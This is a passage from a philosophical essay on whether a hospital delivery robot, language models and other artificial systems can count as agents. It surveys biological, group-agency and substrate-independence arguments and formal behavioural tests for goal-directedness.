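- p > O/(U + O)

A break-in at the drug store might cost nine times as much as an unnecessary second lock, so the staff should fit the lock if p is above 0.10. Losing samples on the unfamiliar route might cost nine times as much as sending a porter unnecessarily, so they should rely on the robot only if p is above 0.90. In the original example, p was 0.69 after one observation, so the staff should fit the second lock and still send the porter.

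Both decisions rest on the same belief about whether the robot is an agent. If the staff let the consequences of a mistake change that belief, they would have to think the robot was probably an agent when discussing the lock and probably not one when discussing the samples. They would also count those consequences twice, first in the probability and again in the threshold, and carry the distorted probability into their next judgment of the robot. A hospital can therefore take precautions against a robot it considers unlikely to be an agent, or refuse to rely on one it considers likely to be an agent, without prejudice in either case.

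## Whether agency itself depends on what the agent is made of

If agency required a living body, a viewer of the hospital floor plan who ruled out from the start that any robot is an agent would be right, even though she looks prejudiced. The robot could find its way round any number of ladders without being an agent, just as a wax apple does not become a fruit by looking more like one. Some biologists and philosophers hold views close to this. Others think the material makes no difference. They point to companies as agents that are not organisms, or imagine replacing a person's brain piece by piece.

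### What a bacterium has and a robot lacks

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares definitions from robotics, AI and biology and finds that they share the idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. The paper derives three conditions for agency from this idea.

The first is individuality, which means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundaries depended on an observer in this way, the observer's own boundaries would depend on another observer, and so on without end. A cell's boundary doesn't depend on an observer, because the cell produces its own membrane.

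The agent must also be the source of its activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. Spending energy is not the test, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still acting. Nor is the movement itself, because someone diving off a cliff moves through the air much like someone falling off it. The diver differs in having changed the terms of the interaction by jumping. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as:

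- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other, such as having solid ground underfoot. The first two equations treat system and environment alike. In the third, the system's state changes one of the conditions, p, during a limited time T, which creates the asymmetry. The diver, for example, uses her muscles to leave the solid ground, and gravity then pulls her down.

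Finally, the activity must be able to succeed or fail by a norm of the system's own. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aim at nothing. The paper applies all three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
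| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each judgment of agency applies to a single interaction. The kitten is an agent when it chases a ball of wool, but not while its mother warms it.

The biological case rests mainly on its explanation of where norms come from. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing without doing anything, a bacterium lasts only because its chemistry keeps using food to rebuild its proteins and membrane as they break down. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching, so swimming toward poison is a failure by a standard that nobody gave it.

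The delivery robot has no such standard. If it waits at the fire door until the blood samples spoil, the hospital's plan has failed, but the robot is no worse off. It could be switched off for a month and be much the same afterwards. Somebody gave it its goal, and any other goal would have suited it equally well. On this view, the robot no more wants to deliver the samples than an alarm clock wants us to get up. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function fixed from outside.

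Under their full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also adjusts its dealings with the environment in ways that help keep it going. Living things meet this definition, but an agent need not be alive. The definition still does not mention any material, so the processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits.

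Including habits helps answer the objection that people often act against their own survival. A hunger striker harms her body for a cause, but if a person is also a web of habits and commitments that sustain one another, she is still maintaining part of herself. This answer also makes it harder to exclude machines. If habits can supply an agent's norms, a machine whose patterns of behaviour sustained one another might have norms too, and Barandiaran and colleagues suggest using robots to explore the idea. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still treats agency as a matter of organised autonomy, from the simplest protocell to a human being.

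### Jaeger on mimicry

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that AI "agents" only imitate agency. He grounds agency in autopoiesis, the ability of a living thing to manufacture itself. In a cell, each part of this process makes another part possible. Metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only in the cell's regulated interior. Some of them form the membrane and its transport system, which regulate the interior and let in what metabolism needs.

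Jaeger writes that the difference between living and non-living matter is "one of organization rather than composition", since both contain the same chemical elements. He accepts that a program could simulate self-manufacture, and notes that researchers have long produced something like it in cellular automata, grids of squares that change according to fixed rules. He doubts that the simulation would be an agent, because computers keep software separate from hardware so that the same machine can run many programs. A language model, for example, does not have to build the chips it runs on. A cell has no such separation, because its genes specify the enzymes that read and copy them, and those enzymes work only after folding in conditions that the whole cell maintains.

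Jaeger therefore requires an organisation that produces its own material parts, which doesn't explicitly rule out silicon. An automated factory that mined its own ore and made all its own replacement parts, including the chips that ran its control programs, would be much more like a cell than any language model is. Jaeger might still object, because he denies agency to purely algorithmic systems even when they control a robot, and he expects that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. But it is hard to see why the separation of software from hardware would still matter if the software could exist only on hardware it had built.

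### Language models under the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They find that the models fail the individuality condition, because people and equipment sustain the models and nothing the models write helps to produce them. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the trained network or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

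The models also fail on norms. Engineers choose the measure of error used in training, and a model's mistakes don't endanger it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often identify its mistake when asked, but never does so unprompted. That evidence is now weaker, because models trained to reason at length often correct themselves unprompted. Their main objection still stands, because the standard such a model applies comes from its training.

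Language models partly meet the condition that an agent be the source of its own activity. A model only responds to prompts, but each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Developers can add memory, planning, self-checking and tools, which let the model initiate more of its activity.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is a "library-that-talks". They acknowledge that it could comfortably count as an agent under a computational theory, which defines the mind by the capacity to draw inferences from representations of the world. They and a supporter of that theory could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

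### Six programs that had to earn their keep

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models something like the self-maintenance they lack. They built six agents on OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun, and gave them long-term memory, internet access and a budget. Every call to the underlying model cost money, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. Each agent also rewrote the files that set its identity and instructions for its next session.

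After about twelve weeks, the agents could not support themselves. None earned enough to keep going on the starting balance of $600, so from 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by one of the agents, the first money any of them had earned on its own. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that is good at solving a problem set by someone else is much worse at finding and solving the problems that matter for its own survival.

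The agents acted more spontaneously over time, but this is weak evidence that they had acquired norms of their own. The researchers had removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. They accept that they cannot separate the effect of these changes from anything that emerged by itself. They had also written the rule that linked money to survival, and they stepped in when it would have ended the experiment, whereas a starving cell falls apart without anyone deciding that it should. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that their agents are autopoietic.

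A later version that earned enough to rent its own servers would be a harder case. Depending on a computing company need not disqualify it, since animals depend on food they didn't make. Whether it would count as an agent depends on which account is right. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes strong autopoietic views, which tie autonomy to metabolism, from "soft" organisational views, which allow artificial forms of self-maintenance.

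*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that a physical process counts as computation only because an observer interprets it that way, so no purely computational process can have norms of its own. The argument is plausible for meaning, since somebody has to decide that a pattern of voltages stands for the number seven. It is less convincing for behaviour, because the robot's circuits turn its wheels away from the closed door whether or not anyone interprets them.

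*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) denies agency to AI systems built around optimisation because of their architecture, not because they aren't alive. It argues that a system needs a particular architecture to be governed by norms, and it applies the same criteria to biological, artificial and institutional systems. Its notion of agency is closer to acting for reasons than to goal-directed choice.

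| Account | What an agent needs | Could an artificial self-maintaining system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | A self-sustaining network of processes that regulates its dealings with its environment | Yes |
| Strong autopoietic views | Metabolic self-production | Only if it had a metabolism |
| Jaeger | Physical self-manufacture, with software and hardware inseparable | Not as a program on a digital computer |
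| *From Maps to Metabolism* | Self-producing organisation with norms of its own | Not if it is purely computational |
| *Agency and Architectural Limits* | An architecture that norms can govern | Yes, with the right architecture |

None of these accounts requires carbon or neurons, so none supports denying that a robot is an agent only because it is made of silicon. Requiring metabolism comes close to requiring a particular material, because metabolism is a chemical process. A viewer who denies that the robot is an agent because it does nothing to keep itself in existence could apply the same test to a human or a machine.

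### Whether the goal has to be the agent's own

The porter's goal also came from the hospital. Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that he has made it his own and that his success or failure affects him. The robot's failures might affect it too, since in reinforcement learning a reward or penalty changes how the system behaves next time. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a system's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from its having its own standard of success. It says that reinforcement learning captures an important aspect of normativity, because evaluation becomes part of the system's continuing activity. A defender of the biological case can accept this and still say that the penalty only changes the robot, whereas starvation harms a bacterium.

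Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, while the systems form their own sub-goals and plans. AlphaZero's designers gave it the goal of winning at chess, but it learned by playing against itself and found moves no human had taught it.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "agency". If it means goal-directed choice, where the robot's goals came from doesn't determine whether it has agency. The biological accounts describe something stronger, a system that pursues goals because its own continued existence is at stake. Today's delivery robots lack agency in that sense, but a viewer may still be right to say that the robot took the lift in order to deliver the samples.

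Defenders of the stronger sense can reply that the weaker one includes too much. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that the concept of agency becomes useless if people apply it wherever an observer can identify a preferred state. A marble in a bowl, for example, always returns to the bottom, but even the weaker sense excludes it because it does not select among actions. The paper includes Barandiaran and colleagues in the approach it criticises, although they explicitly reject norms that exist only for an observer. Their account of interactional asymmetry is more open to the criticism, because they admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition that the system changes or as an ordinary variable, so the account still depends partly on an observer.

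### Companies as agents

Philosophers who think agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of often start with groups. *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017) sets out the conditions for agency from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how things should be, and a capacity to process both and act on them. Its states must also fit the environment, one another and its actions well enough to meet basic standards of rationality. A company can satisfy these conditions without a brain or body of its own.

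It might seem that a company's attitudes are just those of its members. A well-known problem in List and Pettit's work shows why they can come apart. Suppose three hospital managers agree to buy a delivery robot only if it is both safe and affordable:

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

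The majority views are inconsistent, although each manager's views are consistent. To be rational as a group, the committee can vote on safety and affordability and accept the conclusion that follows. It will then buy the robot, even though two of its three members think it should not. The committee's decision depends on how it combines its members' views as well as on the views themselves.

This shows that an agent need not be a single organism, but not that agents can exist without any organisms, because a committee still consists of living people with goals of their own. A company may even satisfy the self-maintenance account, since it has to keep earning money to stay in business.

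Laukyte argues that artificial agents that meet the same conditions as groups should have similar rights, but notes that List and Pettit seem to reject the parallel, contrasting a "bare-bones" robot with the full agency of a group. List later took a different view in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which treats both groups and AI systems as non-human, goal-directed agents that can affect the social world. He tentatively argues that some AI systems could qualify as responsible moral agents.

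Laukyte's version supports treating groups and machines consistently, but it leaves open whether either has real goals. Drawing on Dennett's intentional stance, she asks only whether we can interpret a system's behaviour as if it were rational, and she adds that a thermostat can pass this test without wanting anything.

### Five dimensions of artificial agency

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), replaces a single test with a profile. He describes an AI system's agency along five dimensions:

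- how far it is directed towards goals
- how autonomous it is
- how directly it can affect the world
- how far ahead it can plan
- how far it can act for reasons

A system may be high on one dimension and low on another. The delivery robot can affect the world directly by carrying samples, but may plan only as far as the next ward. A chess program plans many moves ahead but may affect nothing beyond the board.

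None of Dung's five dimensions mentions a material, and neither do Chai and Railton's seven capacities. Chai and Railton call the combination of capacities a "functional kind" because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. A profile also narrows the biological objection. If people chose all of the robot's goals, this may be a reason to rate its autonomy lower, but the robot could still score well for planning. Someone who thinks an agent must have goals of its own will not accept this, because on that view no amount of planning makes up for their absence. Dung's dimensions can't settle that dispute, but they help people describe systems without settling it first.

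### Replacing a porter's neurons

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine replacing a person's parts with artificial ones, one small piece at a time. Their argument concerns rights. A version about agency could run as follows:

1. The hospital porter is an agent.
2. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with an electronic device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would have done.
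3. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so his brain works as before and he behaves as before.
4. Replacing one neuron in this way cannot turn an agent into a non-agent.
5. The surgeon repeats the operation until no neurons are left.
6. The porter, who now has an electronic brain, is still an agent.

A critic can challenge step 2 because neurons do more than pass on electrical signals. They also respond to hormones, release chemicals into the surrounding tissue and grow new connections, and a device without these functions would eventually change how the porter behaved. Engineers could add the missing functions, but each addition might make the device more like a living cell. If only a living cell could do everything that mattered, the argument would not extend to silicon. Schwitzgebel and Garza say only that a person would keep her moral status *if* someone could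 make artificial parts that contributed identically to her psychology.

A critic can also reject step 4. A living neuron helps to maintain itself, while the device may need a technician. The porter loses a little self-maintenance with each operation. Each loss is trivial, but together some 86 billion of them may not be. Similarly, removing grains one at a time eventually eliminates a heap of sand, even though no single grain makes the difference. The critic therefore doesn't have to name the operation at which agency ends.

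She does have to explain what has been fading. Throughout the operations, the porter still notices closed doors and chooses the lift in order to deliver his samples, so he has lost no agency in the weak sense. He also still eats, breathes and heals, and he uses his electronic brain to find food. Because he maintains himself as a whole, he may still be an agent in the stronger sense defined by Barandiaran and colleagues. To remove his self-maintenance, the surgeon would also have to replace the rest of his body with parts that could not sustain themselves.

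Schwitzgebel and Garza also have to assume that the replacement preserves consciousness, which a critic can deny. The version of the argument about agency in the weak sense requires only that the capacities to represent, choose and pursue are preserved, and it is clearer that a part with the same function would preserve those. But this version supports only the possibility of an electronic agent that copies a human brain neuron by neuron, and a delivery robot is organised quite differently.

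### From moral status to agency

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes a well-known principle that seems to rule out discrimination by material. The principle of substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in the substrate that implements them.

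The no-relevant-difference argument, put forward by Schwitzgebel and Garza, has two premises:

- If one entity deserves a particular degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must explain this.
- Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any such respect.

They conclude that some possible AIs deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings. They also propose that only psychological and social properties matter directly, so being made of silicon or flesh matters only through its effects on those properties.

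Both principles concern moral status, which does not always accompany agency. A newborn baby matters greatly but can plan very little, and a company may be an agent without being able to suffer. Applying Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle to agency would mean replacing it with the claim that substrate makes no difference to agency once functional organisation is fixed, and that claim needs its own defence. One could try to derive a similar claim from the original principle by adding that a difference in agency always makes a difference to moral status, other things being equal. Two beings with the same functionality and experience have the same moral status under the principle, so they would also have to be alike in agency. But someone who believes that agency requires a living body and matters morally would reject the original principle.

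The no-relevant-difference argument is easier to adapt. Most people would accept that if the porter is an agent and the robot is not, some difference between them must explain it. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that anyone who cannot name a relevant difference invites suspicion of bias. Defenders of the biological case can answer that the porter maintains himself and the robot does not, so their opponents have to show that this difference is irrelevant to agency.

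Defenders of the biological case could accept that some possible AIs are like us in every respect relevant to agency. For Schwitzgebel and Garza, an AI need not be programmed or made of silicon. They discuss the replicants in the film *Blade Runner*, which are manufactured but biologically almost human. Jaeger could accept such an artificial organism as an agent and still deny that any program on a digital computer is one.

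Extending the argument to silicon by stipulating that a machine has the same psychology as a person would assume what the argument has to prove, because that psychology includes the capacity to pursue goals. A better argument would start with more specific abilities, such as representing a closed door, comparing routes and learning from a failed delivery, and then show that a system with enough of these abilities is an agent even if it does nothing to keep itself in existence.

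## Testing for agency without reference to substrate

If agency means selecting actions in pursuit of goals, a tester can look for it without knowing whether a system is made of neurons or silicon. Two groups of researchers, most of them at DeepMind, have turned this idea into formal tests. One test compares how well a goal and a fixed rule each explain the system's behaviour. The other changes the consequences of the system's actions and checks whether its behaviour changes too.

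### A goal or a fixed rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system as a "device" if it follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and as an "agent" if it chooses outputs to achieve a goal. An observer records what the system did and computes two likelihoods. M_device is the probability of that behaviour averaged over a set of possible rules. M_agent is its probability averaged over a set of possible goals, assuming that the system plans well but sometimes makes mistakes. If the observer starts with a 50% probability of each, Bayes' rule gives:

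- P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

This example applies their formulas to an invented route. The hospital's corridors are one square wide, and the dot can move up, down, left or right. Already heading right, it moves three squares right, three up and three right to reach the laboratory. It makes both turns at junctions where the square ahead is free. Every other route there is longer, and the laboratory is one of four possible destinations.

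Suppose first that the dot is a device that reacts only to whether the square ahead is free and which way it last moved. If it meets the same situation *n* times and responds with the four moves *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* times, the probability of those responses is

- 3! × a! × b! × c! × d! / (n + 3)!

This averages over every possible tendency to move in each direction. After moving right, the dot faced a free square six times and went right five times and up once, which has a probability of 1/504. After moving up, it faced a free square three times and went up twice and right once, which has a probability of 1/60. M_device is the product of these two probabilities, 1/30,240.

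If the dot is an agent heading for the laboratory, all nine of its moves were the best available. An agent with error rate ε would make nine such moves with probability (1 − ε)⁹, which averages 1/10 if every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Since the laboratory is one of four equally likely goals, it contributes 1/40 to M_agent. The other goals add a little more, but even without them the probability of agency is (1/40) / (1/40 + 1/30,240), or about 0.999. The goal explains both turns, whereas under the rule they are lapses from the usual response.

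The result is the opposite for a dot on patrol, which goes twice round a square loop with three moves on each side and turns only where a wall blocks it. M_device is about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ for this path. If each destination lies beyond its own side exit from the loop, half the dot's moves are wrong for any given destination, so M_agent is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the probability of agency is about 0.0001.

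Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle in a grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Their devices could react to 24 situations because they could also recognise each balloon.

| What the triangle did | Probability of agency |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 0.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 1.00 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | 1.00 |
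| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The random walk shows that the test only compares the two descriptions. Neither explained the walk well, but the formula always divides all the probability between them.

### Goals left off the list

To use this test, the observer needs a clearly identified system, a record of its inputs and outputs, a set of rules, a set of goals and a model of the surroundings. The observer doesn't need to know what the system is made of, but has to choose the sets of rules and goals, and a poor choice can change the result.

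In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. When the researchers allowed for changes of goal, the probability of agency was almost 1. When they assumed a single goal throughout, the fixed rule explained the same route far better than agency did. The test can also miss agency when the agent's goal is not on the list. The triangle that turned at walls might have been trying to avoid them, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

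The error rate allows for some irrationality, as the 66-step route shows, but it suits occasional slips better than false beliefs. In the balloon experiments, the planner had the whole map, so a porter who walked to a fire door without knowing it was shut would seem to have chosen badly. The general version of the theory can model an agent that learns its surroundings, but the observer then has to work out what the agent believed at each step.

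The test uses only behaviour, so a stored table can pass it. Block's conversation machine, for example, would count as an agent if a simple goal explained its replies better than the available rules did. Orseau and colleagues accept something close to this. They mention the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

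If the set of rules contains every possible program, some "devices" will themselves be planners with goals, which limits how much better the agent description can do. The researchers considered penalising programs that take a long time to run, but then almost everything might look like an agent unless they also handicapped the agents.

### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. They argue that a test based only on what a system actually does may mistake other things for agents. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it isn't an agent by their definition because it would do the same thing if the pipe were wider.

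Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the researchers usually put the cheese on the left instead, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

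The same intervention also works on a thermostat. Suppose an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room when switched on. An ordinary thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Its rule has not changed, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. Suppose the engineer then replaces the thermostat with a controller that keeps learning from the occupants' comfort ratings. The controller makes the same mistake at first, but after enough bad ratings it learns to switch the heater on when the room is hot.

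The engineer still has to check that the controller changed because of what its actions achieve. She disconnects its switch, so that nothing it does affects the room, and then changes which temperature gets good ratings. If its rule still changes in response, the effect of its actions can't be the reason, and the controller fails the test. The researchers can use a similar test to separate the mouse's ends from its means. If they arrange things so that where the mouse ends up doesn't affect whether it finds the cheese, it should stop adjusting to the ice. That would show that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

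If the controller stops learning, it fails the test, as the thermostat does. But engineers who had known about the altered heater would have designed a different thermostat, and training the controller with that heater would have produced a different rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count the training process that produces a controller as an agent, but generally not the finished controller alone. AlphaGo's policy network could thus pass the first test and fail the second for reasons unrelated to its chips.

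### What the intervention demands

Researchers can't run this test from a recording alone, because they must choose the variables, change how those variables depend on one another, and give the system a way to learn of the changes. This is fairly easy in a simulation and much harder in a working hospital. Researchers don't need to know the system's ultimate goal in advance, but it must be among the variables they choose. If it isn't, the procedure will label a means to that goal as the goal.

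Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure works only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available option. A porter who keeps walking out of habit to a lift that a colleague has told him is broken would therefore get the same result as a thermostat. A stored table does worse here than in the first test because it has no entry for an unexpected change. But a table with a response to every change the researchers tried would pass, so they should include changes that its makers could not have foreseen.

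The procedure also makes mistakes when several agents are involved. If a porter and a robot want exactly the same outcome, it treats them as one agent. It can miss a decision that benefits the agent only because someone else changes her behaviour in response. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the procedure finds an agent in one version of a causal model but not in an otherwise essentially identical version without the variables describing how other variables work. The paper proposes a graded measure based on how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a particular goal predicts its choices.

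### Combining behaviour with what is inside

Since stored tables can pass behavioural tests, it seems sensible to look inside the system as well. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) compares two ways of studying agency. A field biologist watches what an unknown species does, while a physiologist looks for the mechanism behind its behaviour. Philosophers who require a faculty of reason and biologists who require self-maintenance both take the physiologist's approach, because they start with clear examples of agents and look for what is inside them.

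Researchers who study only mechanisms may exclude an agent because it is built differently from the ones they know, while those who study only behaviour may see agency where there is none, as Heider and Simmel's students did with moving triangles. Wong argues that we need both kinds of evidence. If we discovered that nothing inside a system could plausibly support agency, we would stop considering it an agent, however much it behaved like one.

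Wong applies this method to ChatGPT. Its conversation is impressive, and part of its training uses rewards, which may give it goals in some sense. But it did poorly on specific tests of reasoning such as ARC, a set of visual puzzles. In humans and other animals, general abilities rest on more specific ones, so Wong considers this mismatch a reason for doubt. The test results are out of date, because later models have done far better on the original version of ARC, but researchers can still use the method to check whether a system's general performance rests on abilities that would explain it.

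### Language models in a maze

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't pursue the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these by first measuring what a model can do on subtasks, then checking whether it uses those abilities in a larger task. For example, a model that can measure an object repeatedly should take enough measurements to get an accurate estimate. A less capable model that fully uses its abilities can therefore score higher for goal-directedness than a more capable one that stops early.

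In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural and internal evidence, much as Wong recommends. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model attempted each of 300 mazes, 7 to 15 squares across, ten times. Its moves were less accurate in larger and more obstructed mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring a particular direction.

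The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of attempts. The model could have been making errors on its way to the goal square or pursuing a second goal, so an observer using Orseau's formula would have to decide whether to put "get the key" on the list.

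Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called probes to read information from the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. That helps with the problem of false beliefs, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right according to the model's map. But a probe can recover information that a model never uses. Researchers could test whether the model uses the map by altering it and seeing whether the model's moves change accordingly.

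The results cover one model in simple mazes. The researchers chose mazes that the model could see in full because language models, including the most advanced, did badly when they could see only part of the maze. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues had also tested only small grids.

Other criteria can give odd results. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) concludes that language-model agents have agency but not intelligence, because they don't monitor themselves or adapt when an interaction goes wrong. One of its conditions for agency is choice, which means that the action remains partly uncertain even when the situation is known. Language models meet this condition because they pick their words partly at random, so a model would apparently lose its choice if an operator removed the randomness. Orseau's ideal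 agent, by contrast, always takes the best action, so it is completely predictable when only one action is best.

### Whether the verdict depends on the observer

These disagreements might suggest that agency is partly up to the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on a "reference frame" made up of four choices:

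- where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings
- which causal variables to use in deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

They go through these in turn, using conditions for agency that come largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. When a person holds a stick, the system can be defined to include the stick or leave it out. A causal model may contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs a further principle to dismiss such goals, such as whether they help to predict anything. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if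 any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

That last choice affects language models directly. A model's internal settings are fixed after training, but if it reads that the lift now goes only to the basement, it may choose the stairs. Under Kenton's test, this could count either as a changed rule or as the same rule applied to a new input.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they say researchers have no settled way to choose a frame. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) reach similar conclusions. They develop the mathematics of treating a system "as if" it were an agent, and the second paper notes that an observer can usually do this in many different ways for the same system.

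Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop feeling hungry, since all three goals may lead to the same behaviour. They also imagine a maze with no cheese in it, where looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering. Both cases make it hard to identify a particular goal, but they matter less for deciding whether a system has any goal. In Orseau's formula, M_agent adds up the contributions of all the goals on the list, so three goals that explain the mouse's behaviour equally well all support calling it an agent.

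### A frame is not a label

A verdict about agency may change when researchers change the boundary or the list of goals, and still stay the same when they keep those fixed and replace the word "porter" with "robot". Speed also depends on the frame but not on what is moving. A seated train passenger and her suitcase are both at rest relative to the train, and both move at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Frame-dependence therefore doesn't justify judging agency differently because of a label. Anyone can inspect a stated frame, apply it to both the porter and the robot, and object to it, which is much harder with an unstated reaction to a word.

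The reply is weakest where people choose the frame. A judge could draw the porter's boundary around his whole body, but exclude the robot's route-planning software because it runs on a computer in the basement. She could also count any flexible response by the porter as adaptation, but require the robot to learn something new. Researchers can prevent this by applying the same rules to every carrier, but those rules can still favour one side. If the frame requires an agent to have a metabolism, it will exclude the robot whatever label the judge sees. Defenders of the biological accounts would say that it should. Distinguishing frames from labels cannot show that they are wrong, but they do then have to defend the requirement openly.

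On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, intelligence depends partly on observers' responses. If agency does too, seeing the label might be part of the normal conditions for judging it rather than a distraction. A defender of blind judgment could reply that a label may mislead people about agency just as a coloured lamp misleads them about colour, which is why they judge colours in daylight. An opponent could answer that not knowing what you are looking at is hardly a normal condition either. Turing hid his witnesses, which suggests that he would have sided with the defender, at least about intelligence. But a theory that relies on normal conditions has to specify them, because the word "normal" does not settle whether they include seeing the label.

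### An assessment procedure

Researchers can still reduce the influence of labels without resolving this dispute. In the hospital, they could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the criteria.** Before anyone sees the results, the researchers write down which sense of agency they mean, their frame and the pass mark. For example, a carrier might have to find an efficient new route after at least eight of ten unexpected changes. Anyone who thinks that an agent must be alive has to say so now.
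2. **Choose the controls.** They include a porter and a robot that both plan their routes, a porter and a robot that both follow a fixed list, and a dot that moves at random. If the planning porter fails, the test is probably too hard or measures something else. If the random dot passes, it is too easy.
3. **Hide the source.** Judges see only dots moving at the same speed. The person who lists the possible goals doesn't know the sources either, since she might otherwise think of more goals for the porter.
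4. **Collect blind ratings.** Judges rate how far each carrier selected its actions in order to reach the laboratory, and guess whether it was human. They then read a plain description of how it chose its route and rate it again.
5. **Reveal the label.** The researchers tell half the judges, chosen at random, what each carrier really was. Everyone then gives a final rating.

The judges who learn nothing new are there because people may change their ratings just by thinking again. Suppose that both groups gave the same average ratings before the last step, and that the results were as follows:

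| Invented mean ratings | Before the label | Final, no label | Final, true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning porter | 78 | 77 | 82 |
| Planning robot | 74 | 73 | 59 |
| List-following porter | 25 | 24 | 38 |
| List-following robot | 22 | 21 | 19 |

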